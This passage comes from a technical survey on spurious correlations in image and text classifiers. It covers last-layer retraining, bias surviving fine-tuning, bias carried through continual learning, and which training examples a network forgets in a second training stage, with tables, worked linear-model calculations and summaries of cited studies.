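The hidden layer has fewer neurons than the input has values, so its neurons mix the two features. When the core feature makes up only a small part of the mixture, the new last layer has to amplify it, which also amplifies the now useless spurious part. Ye and colleagues proved that if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise and training has run long enough, the error after retraining is at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the best possible error. If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the spurious noise, this factor is 1.25. If the core noise is larger, they proved a lower bound on the error that grows with the same ratio.

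Ye and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in the training and retraining data while keeping the test labels clean. As a baseline, they retrained the last layer on ImageNet features without a first stage. On Waterbirds, the first stage raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points over this baseline when no labels were flipped, but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were flipped. The harm began at 6%, just above the 5% noise of the background. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. Only the direction of these changes carries over to other work, because the groups were defined by the spurious feature alone.

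Freeze then Train first selects the directions along which the pretrained features vary most, without using the labels, and freezes them. ERM then trains the remaining features. With 10% of labels flipped, retraining the last layer after this procedure gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.6% after ordinary ERM. Freezing all the selected features and training none gave 93.1%, so at this noise level the protection came from the features pretrained on ImageNet, and training more features with ERM did not help.

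Label noise is a particular danger for methods that look for minority examples among the network's mistakes. Two such methods fell from over 93% to about 78% in the same test. AFR was not one of them, but a mislabelled example usually has a low p̂, so AFR would give it a large weight.

### Features that mix the lesion with a patch

Le and colleagues applied DFR to classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training data, 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch stuck to the skin. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

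| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

After retraining, the classifier detected many more cancers, but its false alarm rate on benign lesions without a patch rose from about 6% to 22%. Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improved from 64.4% to 85.8%, because they keep tracking the group that was worst under ERM. By the usual definition, it improved only to 77.7%, since a different group is worst after retraining.

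After retraining, images in both classes were easier to classify with a patch than without one. Patches should have made little difference if the output no longer depended on them. They may have helped because the network can distinguish pasted patches from photographed ones, which would let it infer the label from a patch in either class. Le and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Le and colleagues examined single neurons in the representation, using maps of the image regions that activate each one. Some neurons responded only to the patch, and DFR gave them zero weight. Others responded only to the lesion. Still others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and DFR gave some of these large weights. The clean separation into core and spurious subnetworks in the Boolean experiments therefore does not always hold in photographs. The evidence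 consists of selected examples, and activation maps can mislead, as the researchers acknowledge.

ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, and retraining the last layer only partly corrects this. When shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 follows shape in only 21% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34% by retraining its last layer on stylised images, in which texture no longer helps. Training the whole network on the same images gave 81%. Retraining the last layer changes how the network weights its existing features, but learning better shape features requires changing the earlier layers.

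## Fine-tuning the whole network on balanced data

Full fine-tuning can rebuild a network's features, so it seems more thorough than last-layer retraining, but whether it works depends on the second dataset. To stop a bird classifier from relying on lakes, someone could collect equal numbers of photos of birds on land and on water, or photograph every bird against a plain wall. In the balanced photos, relying on lakes causes errors that training corrects, but the plain-wall photos contain no lakes, so the reliance causes no errors there.

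### When the second dataset lacks the feature

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the problem with a linear classifier. If labels are 0 or 1, the gradient of the logistic loss on one example is

(σ(w · x) − y) · x,

which is a multiple of the input x. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights by a combination of second-stage inputs. If a direction v is at right angles to all those inputs, no step changes w · v, and the classifier responds to v exactly as it did after the first stage. Such directions always exist when the second dataset has fewer examples than each input has values. Salman and colleagues call the survival of a first-stage bias "bias transfer".

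Two coordinates are enough to compare a missing feature with a balanced one. Let the label be +1 or −1 and the score be γc · x_c + γs · x_s, where the core value x_c always equals the label. Suppose the first stage, at λ = 0.95, stopped at γc = 1 and γs = 2.17, the best spurious margin for that γc. Minority examples, where x_s has the opposite sign to the label, then have a margin of 1 − 2.17 = −1.17, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

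If x_s is zero throughout the second dataset, γs never changes, and every example has the margin γc. If x_s is instead +1 or −1 at random, half the examples have the margin γc + γs and half have γc − γs. With small steps, each of these margins m grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^m), so after training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) it satisfies

m + e^m = m₀ + e^(m₀) + t,

where m₀ is its starting value. The smaller margin grows faster and catches up with the larger one. Since γs is half the difference between them, it shrinks towards zero.

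| Training time t | Feature missing: γc | γs | Margin if the feature misleads | Feature balanced: γc | γs | Margin if the feature misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.17 | −1.17 | 1.00 | 2.17 | −1.17 |
| 10 | 2.42 | 2.17 | 0.25 | 2.74 | 0.77 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 2.17 | 2.42 | 4.68 | 0.13 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 2.17 | 4.73 | 6.91 | 0.01 | 6.90 |

Both classifiers end up correct on examples where the spurious feature misleads. But when the feature is missing from the fine-tuning data, this happens only because γc has outgrown γs. Reversing x_s still moves the score by 4.35, no matter how long training lasts, and this would not show up in group accuracy. In a harder task, where noise keeps γc small, the classifier would also keep making errors on those examples. Weight decay shrinks γs without any data, but slowly, removing about 5% by t = 100 at a typical strength of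 0.0005.

Part of the argument carries over to deep networks. The gradient for each neuron in the first layer is also a multiple of the input, so that layer's response to a missing direction stays the same. Later layers do change, because other features pass through them. This can alter how the output depends on the missing feature, but nothing in the process moves a wrong response towards the right value. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, proved that such changes can do harm. They studied a two-layer linear network whose representation is a single number, with too few second-stage examples to cover all the directions of the first-stage data. Full fine-tuning rescaled the last layer to fit some new directions, which made the network's correct responses wrong in old directions that the examples missed.

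### Yellow squares, dogs and faces

Salman and colleagues tested bias transfer with a planted feature and two natural ones. For the planted feature, they added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the images, and then trained it further on other datasets, such as CIFAR-10. They measured the share of correctly classified test images that the network got wrong after they added a square. Because a square can also hide part of an object, they compared each network with one first trained on images without squares.

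Another network learned to tell cats from dogs using MS-COCO photographs in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. Its second dataset had 485 photographs of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. In the last experiment, a network learned to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA. The first stage used 4,000 young women, 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women, so the two majority groups made up 80% of the data. The second stage used 10,000 other portraits.

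| Spurious feature | Second dataset | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | no squares | bias remains | bias remains, but weaker |
| Yellow square | squares equally common in every class | bias not fully removed | bias removed |
| People with dogs | no people | bias remains | bias remains |
| Gender with age | women only, half of them old | bias remains | bias remains |
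| Gender with age | four equal groups | bias remains | bias remains |

As the linear argument suggests, fine-tuning every weight corrected the inherited bias when the squares were balanced but not when they were left out. The strength of that bias did not depend on how many first-stage images had a square. The failure without squares may not extend beyond ResNet-18, though, because other architectures seemed more robust.

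ImageNet also contains biases that nobody added deliberately. When Salman and colleagues laid a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 images, the predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet shifted heavily towards particular classes. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 showed no such shift. CIFAR-10 has no class for fences, so its training images provided little signal for changing how the pretrained networks responded to the pattern.

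The linear argument cannot fully explain these results, because a task with new classes needs a new last layer, and Salman and colleagues started that layer from random weights. The bias must have survived in the representation. In the first stage, the network learned to associate squares with dogs, so a square probably activates some of the same features as a dog. A new last layer that uses those features for its own classes will then respond to squares too. If the second dataset contains squares, the last layer can cancel this response only if other features single out the square. Full fine-tuning can change the features themselves so that they respond to dogs but not to squares. This explanation is an inference from the results, since the experiments did not examine the representation.

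Gender bias is the exception, because full fine-tuning on four equal groups did not remove it. In every version of the second dataset, networks first trained on biased data were more sensitive to gender than those first trained on balanced data. However, the second stage lasted only about 200 updates (20 passes through 10,000 portraits in batches of 1,024), and the bias might have faded with more.

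### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) measured more precisely what happens when the second dataset lacks the feature. They drew a small box on some CIFAR-10 images, at a position that indicated the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on this data, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows test accuracy when 80% of the images in the first stage had a box. For the last column, they kept the box but replaced the picture behind it with one from another class, so a network that ignored the box would score about 10%.

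| Second stage | No box | Box matches label | Box at random | Picture swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Whole network, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Last layer only | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 64.4% | 63.8% | 18.8% | 48.0% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

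With a small learning rate, the fine-tuned network still followed the box on 91% of the swapped pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal this, because it was almost the same as the best method's. A large learning rate did make the network ignore the box, but Lubana and colleagues warn that such steps probably also distort the useful features, so that fine-tuning needs about as much data as training from scratch. The dependence on the box also changed when every first-stage image had one, because the network had learned nothing else that would help with images without boxes and had to learn a new way to classify them.

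The paper's own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. The first pushes the network away from its old solution by requiring a high loss at points on the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. The second pulls each class's average representation for images with boxes towards its average for images without them. The second term needs images with boxes, so the method succeeds partly by bringing the missing feature back into the data.

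Lubana and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Deep Feature Reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues' method of last-layer retraining. But that method uses a second dataset in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, whereas the experiment with boxes shows what would happen if all the backgrounds were blank.

### How much second-stage data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, and three control networks to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the false-positive rate for women minus that for men. For seven attributes, starting from the gender network made the result no more biased than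 starting from the most biased control. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), it made the result more biased.

Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the second dataset, and when it was harder to see than gender. It also depended on the size of the second dataset. The gender network and the control reached similar levels of bias with about 512 images for earrings, but only with about 4,096 for eyebags. Even then, the networks could still learn a gender bias from the second dataset itself. On a version of the COCO photographs selected for a strong link between objects and gender, however, the difference between the two starting points grew when the second dataset went from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that this dataset was so skewed that the networks still benefited from using the inherited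 correlation.

The researchers then varied the second dataset, starting from networks with general pretraining. In the eyebags task, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags in the test set. The table shows the results for a network pretrained with MoCo, a method that learns from unlabelled images. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with eyebags than to a random image without them. A gap of −0.46 means the false-positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men.

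| Women's share of images with eyebags, second dataset | AUC, different images | Gap, different images | AUC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths without reducing AUC. With the total kept at 1,024 images, choosing different images worked better than reweighting the existing ones. This fits the memorisation results, in which the number of distinct minority examples mattered more than their weight. But MoCo uses no gender labels, so much of the original gap probably came from the second dataset. The experiment shows that a modest change to that dataset can greatly reduce the final bias, but not that it erases an inherited bias.

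### Kinds of object that the first stage never saw

The first stage of training can also omit part of a class. Wang and Russakovsky built tasks in which the class had two forms, such as light hair that could be blond or brown. Before fine-tuning, one network had learned only the first form and another had learned only the second. Even when the fine-tuning dataset contained both forms equally, the network that had missed the second form did worse on that form than the other network. The difference in AUC was 0.124 with 128 images and 0.036 with 1,024.

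They next made the second only 10% of the positive examples and asked what share the disadvantaged network would need to catch up. Raising the share to 30% was enough for 6 of 12 attribute pairs with 128 images, and for 8 of 12 with 1,024 images.

A similar effect appeared with household objects from Dollar Street, a collection that covers many countries and income levels. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, recognised 8.4% of the objects. An answer counted as correct if the right object was among the network's top five guesses. A network pretrained on a more geographically diverse collection scored 13.1%. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20% raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. Accuracy was still low, but the extra Dollar Street images improved it more than the more diverse pretraining did.

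### Biases carried along a sequence of tasks

In continual learning, a network learns several tasks in turn and should not forget the earlier ones. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, studied how this affects the network's reliance on spurious features. In one of their datasets, based on CIFAR-100, some classes were mostly in colour and others mostly in grey. They made the first task biased, balanced the second, and measured how often a correct prediction on the second task became wrong when they changed only the image's colouring.

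Under plain fine-tuning, the first task's bias carried over to the second on the CIFAR images and also on ImageNet images, where the spurious feature was a watermark common in pictures of cartons. It did not carry over on CelebA, where the task was to recognise young faces and the spurious feature was gender. Methods designed to prevent forgetting, such as penalising changes to the weights or replaying stored examples, mostly carried over more bias than plain fine-tuning, and the bias increased when they were set to protect old tasks more strongly. The colour bias could survive training on nine further balanced tasks.

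Lee, Jung and Moon found the same pattern when they compared the network's representations of colour and grey test images from the second task. The two sets of representations were less alike when the first task had been more biased and when the method protected old weights more strongly. The bias from the first task therefore remained in the representation as well as in the last layer.

When the first task was balanced and the second biased, predictions on the first task also came to depend more on colour or gender, most of all under plain fine-tuning. A network that easily loses an old bias can acquire a new one just as easily. Kirichenko and colleagues report a related case in which the main change seems to be in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary and stylised ImageNet pictures, which made it follow shape over texture in 35% of cases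 where the two conflicted. After they fine-tuned it on ordinary pictures, the figure fell to 20.5%, slightly below that of a network that had never seen a stylised picture. Yet the fine-tuned network did better when reused for outlining objects, which suggests that it had kept better shape features but gave them little weight.

Lee, Jung and Moon also tried retraining the last layer on a small, balanced set of stored images after the whole sequence of tasks. With 2,000 stored images, the share of predictions that changed with colour fell from 52.0% to 30.4% in networks trained by plain fine-tuning, and from 28.0% to 16.8% in networks trained with a method that protects old tasks. Accuracy rose in both cases. On CelebA, retraining after plain fine-tuning shrank the accuracy gap between men and women only from 34.3 to 30.3 points, well within the variation between runs. Lee, Jung and Moon acknowledge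 that the representation may still be biased after this retraining.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

Language has so many spurious features that balancing all of them may be impossible. In SNLI, a dataset similar to MultiNLI, 2,368 of the 2,381 training pairs that contain "nobody" are contradictions. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) chose example weights that brought the labels closer to balance for thousands of words at once. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on the reweighted data. To test for bias, they compared the model's accuracy on examples with the usual label for their words to its accuracy on examples with an unusual label.

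The evidence of bias weakened but stayed very strong on SNLI and on a dataset of duplicate questions from Quora. It disappeared on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. These results are p-values, which measure the strength of the evidence that a gap exists but are a poor guide to its size. The reweighting also removed only part of the imbalance, which on SNLI fell from an average of 0.057 per word to 0.040. RoBERTa had not first learned the task from the unbalanced data, so the experiment shows what a model learns from reweighted data rather than whether reweighted data can undo a bias the model already has.

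Networks without any pretraining were also biased on all three datasets, so pretraining cannot be the only cause. On the Quora questions, the evidence of bias in these networks was even stronger after reweighting. One possible explanation, according to Serrano and colleagues, is that weights that balance single words can unbalance pairs of adjacent words, and a large model can learn from those pairs. In SNLI, the average imbalance for a sample of such pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

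A similar problem arises in images with more than one spurious feature, where balancing one gives no assurance about the others. In UrbanCars, a dataset of car images, both the background and a second object are correlated with the label. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that methods that ask a language model to name the spurious feature did worse on this dataset than an ordinary linear classifier on the same frozen representation.

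### Larger pretrained models

Recent studies have looked for bias transfer in larger models. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) started from ten versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, that had similar accuracy but different levels of social bias. They froze each version and a language model called Phi-3, then trained a small network to connect the two so the combined system could describe images and answer questions about them. Across 28 comparisons, the bias of the original CLIP model never significantly predicted the bias of the final system, and the strongest correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

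With only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its more informative finding is that the average similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 at the output of the connecting network. Ramos and colleagues infer that training on the same data for the same language model makes the systems and their biases converge. The biases could still be large after converging. Ramos and colleagues also cite work by Steed and colleagues on text models, in which bias in the fine-tuning data mattered more than bias from pretraining, but changing the fine-tuning data affected only the models without pretraining.

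Full fine-tuning does not remove a shortcut that also works on the fine-tuning data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a pretrained image model with a component that reads the text annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. The component did this on 123 test images (61.5%) before fine-tuning and on 62.5% afterwards, including 121 of the original 123. The annotations were also correlated with disease in the fine-tuning data, so this result is not evidence against balancing.

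*BiasFlow* (2026) instead tests repairing the representation before reusing it. It froze a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA and fitted a new last layer on imbalanced data to recognise smiles. Weakening the gender direction in the representation beforehand raised worst-group accuracy on smiles from 74.0% to 79.6% for a network trained with group DRO. The benefit was inconsistent across methods, but this result suggests that a classifier for a new task can use an old spurious feature as a shortcut.

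### Frozen or full fine-tuning

Lee, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the imbalanced Waterbirds data and then fine-tuned it on 400 images, 100 from each group. Tuning only the last layer gave higher accuracy on balanced test data than tuning the whole network, and the same was true on CelebA. They argue that with so few images, changing every weight overfits and destroys useful features. *SWiFT* (2025), which proposes a method for tuning selected weights, found that full fine-tuning on rebalanced data gave inconsistent results. Tuning only the last layer was generally better, but its accuracy was sometimes poor, which the paper attributes to the network not capturing core features well or not separating them from the biased ones.

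Tuning only the last layer is the right choice only if the network's features are sound. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slide images that look different from hospital to hospital, Lee, Chen and colleagues got 90.1% accuracy by tuning the last layer, 92.3% by tuning the whole network and 95.6% by tuning only the first layer.

Salman and colleagues found that balanced data did not fully remove a bias from frozen features, while Kirichenko and colleagues found that it nearly closed the gap on Waterbirds. These results conflict partly because the teams measured different things. Salman and colleagues tested whether any dependence on the feature remained, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group. Some dependence may well remain in Kirichenko and colleagues' results too. In the replication by Le and colleagues, accuracy on landbirds was still 4.3 points higher on land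 than on water after retraining.

The tasks also differ. On the standard benchmarks, the second stage repeats the first task, so the representation already contains features suited to it. In the experiments with yellow squares, the last layer had to predict new classes from features learned for other classes. This may matter less when the new classes are broad versions of the old ones. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet network to sort pictures into nine broad classes, using images with randomly exchanged backgrounds, and accuracy on such images improved significantly. Their ℓ1 penalty may also help, because it drops features that are no longer useful. No experiment here varies the task and the penalty separately, so how much each contributes can only be inferred.

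The differences in task do not explain the result on age and gender, because both stages had the same classes. Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That fits the yellow square result, where full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the bias, but the gender bias survived full fine-tuning on four equal groups. Lee, Jung and Moon used the same two attributes and found no such bias after plain fine-tuning. The number of images is unlikely to be the cause on its own, since 10,000 is more than twice the number needed for eyebags. The short second stage and the learning rate are more plausible causes, especially the learning rate, which determined the outcome in the experiments with boxes.

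With a few hundred balanced images, the evidence favours tuning only the last layer. Full fine-tuning is more useful when the representation mixes the core and spurious features and there are enough examples to separate them. Lee, Chen and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to do comparatively better with more data, but they varied the amount of data only for blurred and otherwise corrupted images. No one has yet measured how much data full fine-tuning needs to overtake last-layer retraining on spurious correlations.

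## Which individual examples are forgotten in the second stage

Group accuracies do not show which images a network forgets in the second stage, so researchers have to track each image through both stages. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) did this in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, without rebalancing the second stage. They split each dataset in half at random, so both halves had the same mix of groups, apart from chance differences. Their results are a baseline for the effect of further training without rebalancing.

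### Learning time and forgetting time

The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the training data at random into halves A and B.
2. Train the network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly. After each epoch, record which ones it gets right.
3. Continue from those weights on B alone until the network fits B. After each epoch, again record its predictions on A.

The first-split learning time of an example in A is the earliest epoch of step 2 after which the network always classifies it correctly. The second-split forgetting time is the earliest epoch of step 3 after which the network never classifies it correctly again. If the network misclassifies an example, then gets it right again, and then misclassifies it at every epoch after epoch 9, the example's forgetting time is 9. An example that the network still classifies correctly at the end of step 3 has no forgetting time.

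*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) used a different measure, counting how often a network forgot an example within a single training run. Mislabelled images had the highest counts. The paper also tested a second stage on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 "forgettable" images that the network had forgotten at least once and 5,000 "unforgettable" images that it had never forgotten. When training moved on to other data, the network forgot the forgettable images more drastically than it forgot randomly chosen ones. Training on the forgettable images also seemed to help it retain the unforgettable ones.

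### Mislabelled, complex and rare examples

Maini and colleagues describe three kinds of hard example: mislabelled examples, complex examples (from subgroups that are difficult to learn), and rare examples (from subgroups with very few members). Networks tend to learn all three late, so learning time does not distinguish them.

In CIFAR-10, 10% of the labels in both halves were changed to a random wrong class. The network learned many mislabelled images at the same time as correctly labelled ones, but in the second stage it quickly forgot the mislabelled images and never forgot a large fraction of the correctly labelled ones. The table gives the AUC of several measures, which is the probability that a measure ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one.

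| Measure | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of first-stage epochs with a correct answer | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Average first-stage confidence in the label | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Number of times lost in the first stage | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

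In Maini and colleagues' own figures, first-stage confidence did slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and the share of correct epochs did better on CIFAR-100, although they state that forgetting time beats the alternatives on every dataset. Forgetting time has a clearer advantage for choosing bad examples to delete. Deleting the images that the network learned last lowered test accuracy more than deleting random images, because many of the late-learned images were unusual but useful. Deleting the images that the network forgot first did less harm than random deletion, and it raised test accuracy when some labels were wrong.

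The results for text were similar. BERT, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, quickly forgot the sentence "Lacks depth", which the dataset labels as positive.

To test complex examples, Maini and colleagues merged handwritten digits with photographs from CIFAR-10 and gave 10% of each wrong labels. The network learned many of the correctly labelled photographs as slowly as the mislabelled images. In the second stage, however, it retained those photographs and forgot the mislabelled images.

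To study rare examples, the researchers used CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes, such as trees, with five subclasses each, such as maple and oak. Within each broad class, they kept a different number of images for each subclass (500, 250, 125, 64 and 32) and trained the network to recognise the broad class. They repeated this 20 times, varying which subclass was rare. Subclass size was closely related to how long the network took to learn examples, but hardly related to how long it took to forget them.

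The random split puts about 16 images of even the smallest subgroup in each half, so the second stage still contains images similar to the rare ones in the first. The experiment therefore does not test the case that the theory covers, in which a subgroup is missing from the second dataset.

### Why mislabelled examples go first

The theory concerns a linear classifier trained with the exponential loss e^(−margin) on inputs that have far more dimensions than there are training examples. Both halves contain two large groups with opposite labels. Half A, but not half B, also contains one mislabelled example from a large group and one rare example from a third group. Each example's input is its group's average plus random noise, and the group averages are at right angles to one another.

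With labels of +1 and −1, second-stage training changes the weights to

w(t) = w_A + Σⱼ βⱼ yⱼ xⱼ,

where w_A is the first-stage solution, the sum runs over the examples in B, and βⱼ ≥ 0 is the total pull that example j has exerted so far. The margin of an old example i therefore changes by

Σⱼ βⱼ (yᵢ xᵢ) · (yⱼ xⱼ).

Training on an example in B raises the margin of an old example if their inputs are similar and they have the same label, and lowers it if their inputs are similar but they have opposite labels. It has no effect if the inputs are orthogonal.

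Suppose B has 2,500 examples in each of its two large groups, all with equal weight. Each correctly labelled relative of the mislabelled example contributes −1 on average, and every example in B adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The total noise from the 5,000 examples then has a standard deviation of 10 · √5,000 ≈ 707. The mislabelled example's expected total is −2,500, which is large compared with the noise, so it moves steadily towards its true class. The rare example has no relatives in B, so its expected total is 0 and it drifts randomly.

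Maini and colleagues proved that, with high probability, at some point in the second stage the classifier assigns the mislabelled example to its true class while still classifying the rare example correctly. If a fixed fraction of the input values carries the signal, the chance of an exception falls exponentially with the number of input values. A further simulation supports the explanation. When the mislabelled examples came from rare subgroups, and so had almost no similar examples to influence their predictions, the network forgot them about as slowly as correctly labelled rare examples.

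### Unlimited training

In the other theorem, the second stage never ends, and the classifier forgets both examples. It gives the mislabelled example its true label with high probability, but its answer on the rare example is no better than a random guess. It still classifies complex examples correctly if their group is in B.

The proof relies on a result by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If a linear boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss with a small enough step size gives

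w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin classifier for the current training data, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The starting point can affect only ρ(t), so as ln t grows without limit, the direction of w(t) depends less and less on the first stage.

This is consistent with the finding that gradient descent never changes the weights along a direction absent from the second dataset. The old component along that direction stays fixed, as part of ρ(t), while the rest of the weights grow, so its relative influence vanishes.

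The ratio of γs to γc approaches zero extremely slowly. In the earlier calculation for a spurious feature missing from the second dataset, it was still 0.31 (2.17 / 6.90) after a training time of 1,000. Lowering it to 0.1 requires γc = 21.7, which takes a training time of about 2.7 billion. The loss falls like 1/t, but the direction approaches its limit at a rate of 1/ln t, as example weights do, so the limit poorly predicts the results of runs of ordinary length.

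An old example that lies entirely along a missing direction would keep its margin forever. The rare example in the theorem does not, because its noise overlaps slightly with the noise in B. Let s be the margin that B's maximum-margin classifier gives to an old example. If the first stage lasted T steps, the example's margin after t second-stage steps is roughly

ln T + s · ln t.

If s is negative, the margin reaches zero at t = T^(1/|s|). With T = 100, this takes 10,000 steps for a mislabelled example, which might plausibly have s = −0.5, and 10⁴⁰ steps for a rare example, which might have s = −0.05. About half of all rare examples have positive s, so the classifier never forgets them.

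The outcome also depends on the loss. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts this result with losses that reach their minimum at finite weights, such as squared error. With such losses, the final solution depends on the starting point, so the first stage can have a lasting influence.

A penalty on moving away from the old weights has a similar effect. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues proved in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) that when this penalty is very weak, the second stage finds, up to a common scale, the classifier closest to the old one that gives every new example a margin of at least 1. If the old classifier already meets that condition, its relative weights don't change, including the weight on a spurious feature missing from the new data.

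Returning to the old data also prevents forgetting. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) studied linear classifiers trained on several datasets in a repeating cycle, with a fixed number of steps on each. If one boundary can separate the classes in all the datasets, the forgetting per cycle shrinks to zero and the classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution for the combined data. This is a drawback for rebalancing, because alternating between the Waterbirds training set and 224 new balanced images would lead to the solution for a combined set in which 93% of the images still have the matching background.

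### Horses against the sky

Maini and colleagues also trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. The images it forgot earliest included planes with green backgrounds and horses with blue ones, which suggests that it had relied on the background. The researchers show examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how strong the pattern is.

These images are minority examples, yet the network forgot rare examples slowly in the other experiments. The results are compatible because the examples are rare in different senses. The rare example in the theory resembles nothing in the second dataset, whereas a horse against the sky shares its background with many planes, all of which have the opposite label. You et al. likewise compare minority examples to mislabelled ones.

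The formula for margin changes shows when this matters. Let the core feature have strength a and the background strength b. Multiplied by its label, a majority example is (a, b) and a minority example is (a, −b). The product of the two is a² − b², which is negative if the background is the stronger feature. If the majority examples in the second dataset exert a total pull P and the minority examples a total pull Q, the margin of an old minority example changes in proportion to

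P(a² − b²) + Q(a² + b²) = a²(P + Q) − b²(P − Q).

The margin falls if (P − Q)/(P + Q) is greater than a²/b². When all examples pull equally, this ratio of P − Q to P + Q is 2λ − 1, the same factor as at the start of the first stage. In that case, at λ = 0.95, the margin falls if b² is more than 11% larger than a².

At the start of the second stage, however, the network gets many of the new minority images wrong, which makes Q larger than we would expect from their number. Q drops once the network has memorised them, and the push against the old minority images should become strong only then. The early forgetting of horses against the sky may therefore have a second cause. A small disturbance can flip an image if only memorised details keep it on the right side of the boundary.

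### What a balanced second dataset should change

Neither theorem covers a rebalanced second dataset, so the following is an inference from the same formula, not a published result. With groups of equal size, minority examples have the higher loss, so Q is at least as large as P. The margins of old minority examples would then rise whatever the values of a and b, because the new minority examples are related to the old ones and help raise their margins.

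The risk shifts to majority examples that the network got right only because of the background. The table uses the two-number model to show roughly how large this effect is. The first stage again ends at λ = 0.95 with γc = 1 and γs = 2.17. The table gives the margins of five old images after training times of 10 and 100 on new data that is either balanced or as imbalanced as the old data. It leaves out anything the network has memorised about single images, which would add a roughly constant amount to each row.

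| Image from the first stage | Start | Imbalanced, 10 | Imbalanced, 100 | Balanced, 10 | Balanced, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3.17 | 3.74 | 5.35 | 3.51 | 4.81 |
| Landbird on land that looks slightly like a waterbird | 1.97 | 1.78 | 0.96 | 0.22 | −0.81 |
| Landbird on water | −1.17 | −0.48 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 4.55 |
| Landbird on water, mislabelled "waterbird" | 1.17 | 0.48 | −1.97 | −1.97 | −4.55 |
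| Landbird on land, mislabelled "waterbird" | −3.17 | −3.74 | −5.35 | −3.51 | −4.81 |

In the second row, the core value is −0.2 instead of 1. The classifier forgets this image in balanced training but not in imbalanced training, at least for this long. It also forgets the mislabelled landbird on water sooner in balanced training, because the background no longer supports the wrong label.

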